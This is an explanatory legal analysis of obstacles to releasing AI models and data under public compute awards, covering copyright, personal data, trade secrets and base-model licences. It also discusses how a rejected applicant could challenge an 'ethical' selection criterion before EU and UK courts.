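**Copyright** usually restricts the training data most. EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved the right. Research organisations may do so for scientific research even if the owner has reserved it. Britain has a narrower exception, which covers only non-commercial research. These exceptions allow copying for analysis but do not give the developer a right to publish the collection.

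Courts disagree about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training material. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised and could repeat. An online release reaches users in both countries, so a recipient would have to plan for the stricter German ruling or test its model for memorised text.

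**Personal data** in a model can make its release unlawful. In December 2024 the board of EU data protection authorities advised that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the developer can show that the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. If patients later ask a hospital to erase their records, it can change its own model but not the copies that others have downloaded. Removing names before training helps, but rare diseases and unusual dates can still identify a patient.

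**Trade secrets** lose their legal protection once they become public. A company can agree to give up its own secrets in return for computing, but not those of a partner that supplied factory data in confidence. Safety evaluators can examine such data under a confidentiality agreement, so secrecy hinders a commons condition much more than a safety condition. If a public body holds the files, the contract should also specify how that body will handle freedom-of-information requests.

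**A licence on the starting model** can prevent the recipient from meeting the funder's terms, for example when researchers fine-tune Llama. Publishing only the adapter may help, but some licences also cover modifications.

Depositing the files with a library doesn't solve any of these problems, because the library would have no more right to publish them than the recipient has. Before it awards any computing hours, the funder should ask applicants to list their main datasets and starting models and to confirm which outputs they can release. If the law prevents a hospital from publishing its data, the contract can ask for its code and a description of the dataset instead.

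### Can a rejected applicant challenge the word "ethical"?

If EuroHPC refuses the hiring start-up because it considers the project unethical, the start-up can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, because EuroHPC is an EU body. It normally has two months to do so. The start-up could argue that the criterion was too uncertain, or that EuroHPC gave inadequate reasons, misjudged the evidence or treated a similar applicant better.

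The first argument is probably the weakest, because EU courts accept broad terms if the rules make the limits of an official's discretion clear enough. For comparison, the EU's intellectual property office refused to register *Fack Ju Göhte*, the title of a popular German comedy, as a trade mark because it considered the title contrary to "accepted principles of morality". In 2020 the Court of Justice left that test in place but annulled the refusal, because the office had not properly considered evidence that German-speaking audiences accepted the title.

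The hiring start-up would therefore do better to challenge how EuroHPC applied the word "ethical" to its project. If the start-up had submitted a plan to test for discrimination and EuroHPC ignored it, a court could examine that specific omission. If EuroHPC admitted a rival with a similar model and a weaker plan, the start-up could claim unequal treatment. But it would need evidence about the rival's application, and EuroHPC could refuse to disclose confidential business information.

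A British applicant has fewer legal options. The Competition Appeal Tribunal hears challenges to subsidies, but the law firm CMS explains in *DBT introduces two new subsidy control streamlined routes for arts and culture* that awards under a streamlined route cannot be challenged there in the same way as standalone subsidies. The applicant could instead ask the High Court for judicial review, usually within three months.

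English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. In a 1993 case, the Institute of Dental Surgery challenged a poor research rating that had reduced its funding, and the court held that the funder did not have to explain what was essentially an academic judgment. Later courts have required reasons more often, but a scientific funding decision remains difficult to challenge. The *Cloud access call* offered applicants no individual feedback, and if demand was too high, officials would draw lots among those that passed a first filter. An applicant who lost the draw could hardly show that they lost because of a vague criterion.

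Precise criteria matter more if the funder relies on a subsidy exemption. The law firm Browne Jacobson says streamlined awards need objective, transparent selection criteria that potential recipients can see in advance. Requiring only that a project be "ethical" might not meet that standard. The *AI open access call* was better placed to meet it because it asked applicants how they would manage ethical questions, and reviewers can compare plans more objectively than they can judge whether a project is good.

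EU rules on competitive bidding for some environmental aid are stricter still. According to EUR-Lex, clear, non-discriminatory criteria must be published at least six weeks before the deadline, and at least 70% of the weighting must go to the project's contribution to the environmental aim. These rules do not govern computing awards, but a funder could copy the notice period and publish the weight it gives to ethics.

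A usable criterion might require the hiring start-up to plan how it will compare the model's recommendations for men and women and for different ethnic groups, and correct unjustified differences before release. If an application had no such plan, EuroHPC could explain the rejection in one sentence, and a court could check whether the plan was missing. The funder would still need a broader power to refuse harmful projects that nobody had foreseen, but it should then explain the particular harm and let the applicant respond.

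Even a successful court challenge may come too late. The court would normally annul the refusal and tell the funder to decide again, without awarding any GPU-hours itself. If the case took a year, the original three-month allocation would have ended well before the ruling. Most applicants would benefit more from a quick internal review by someone who had not made the first decision, especially if the funder kept a small reserve of GPU-hours for those who won.
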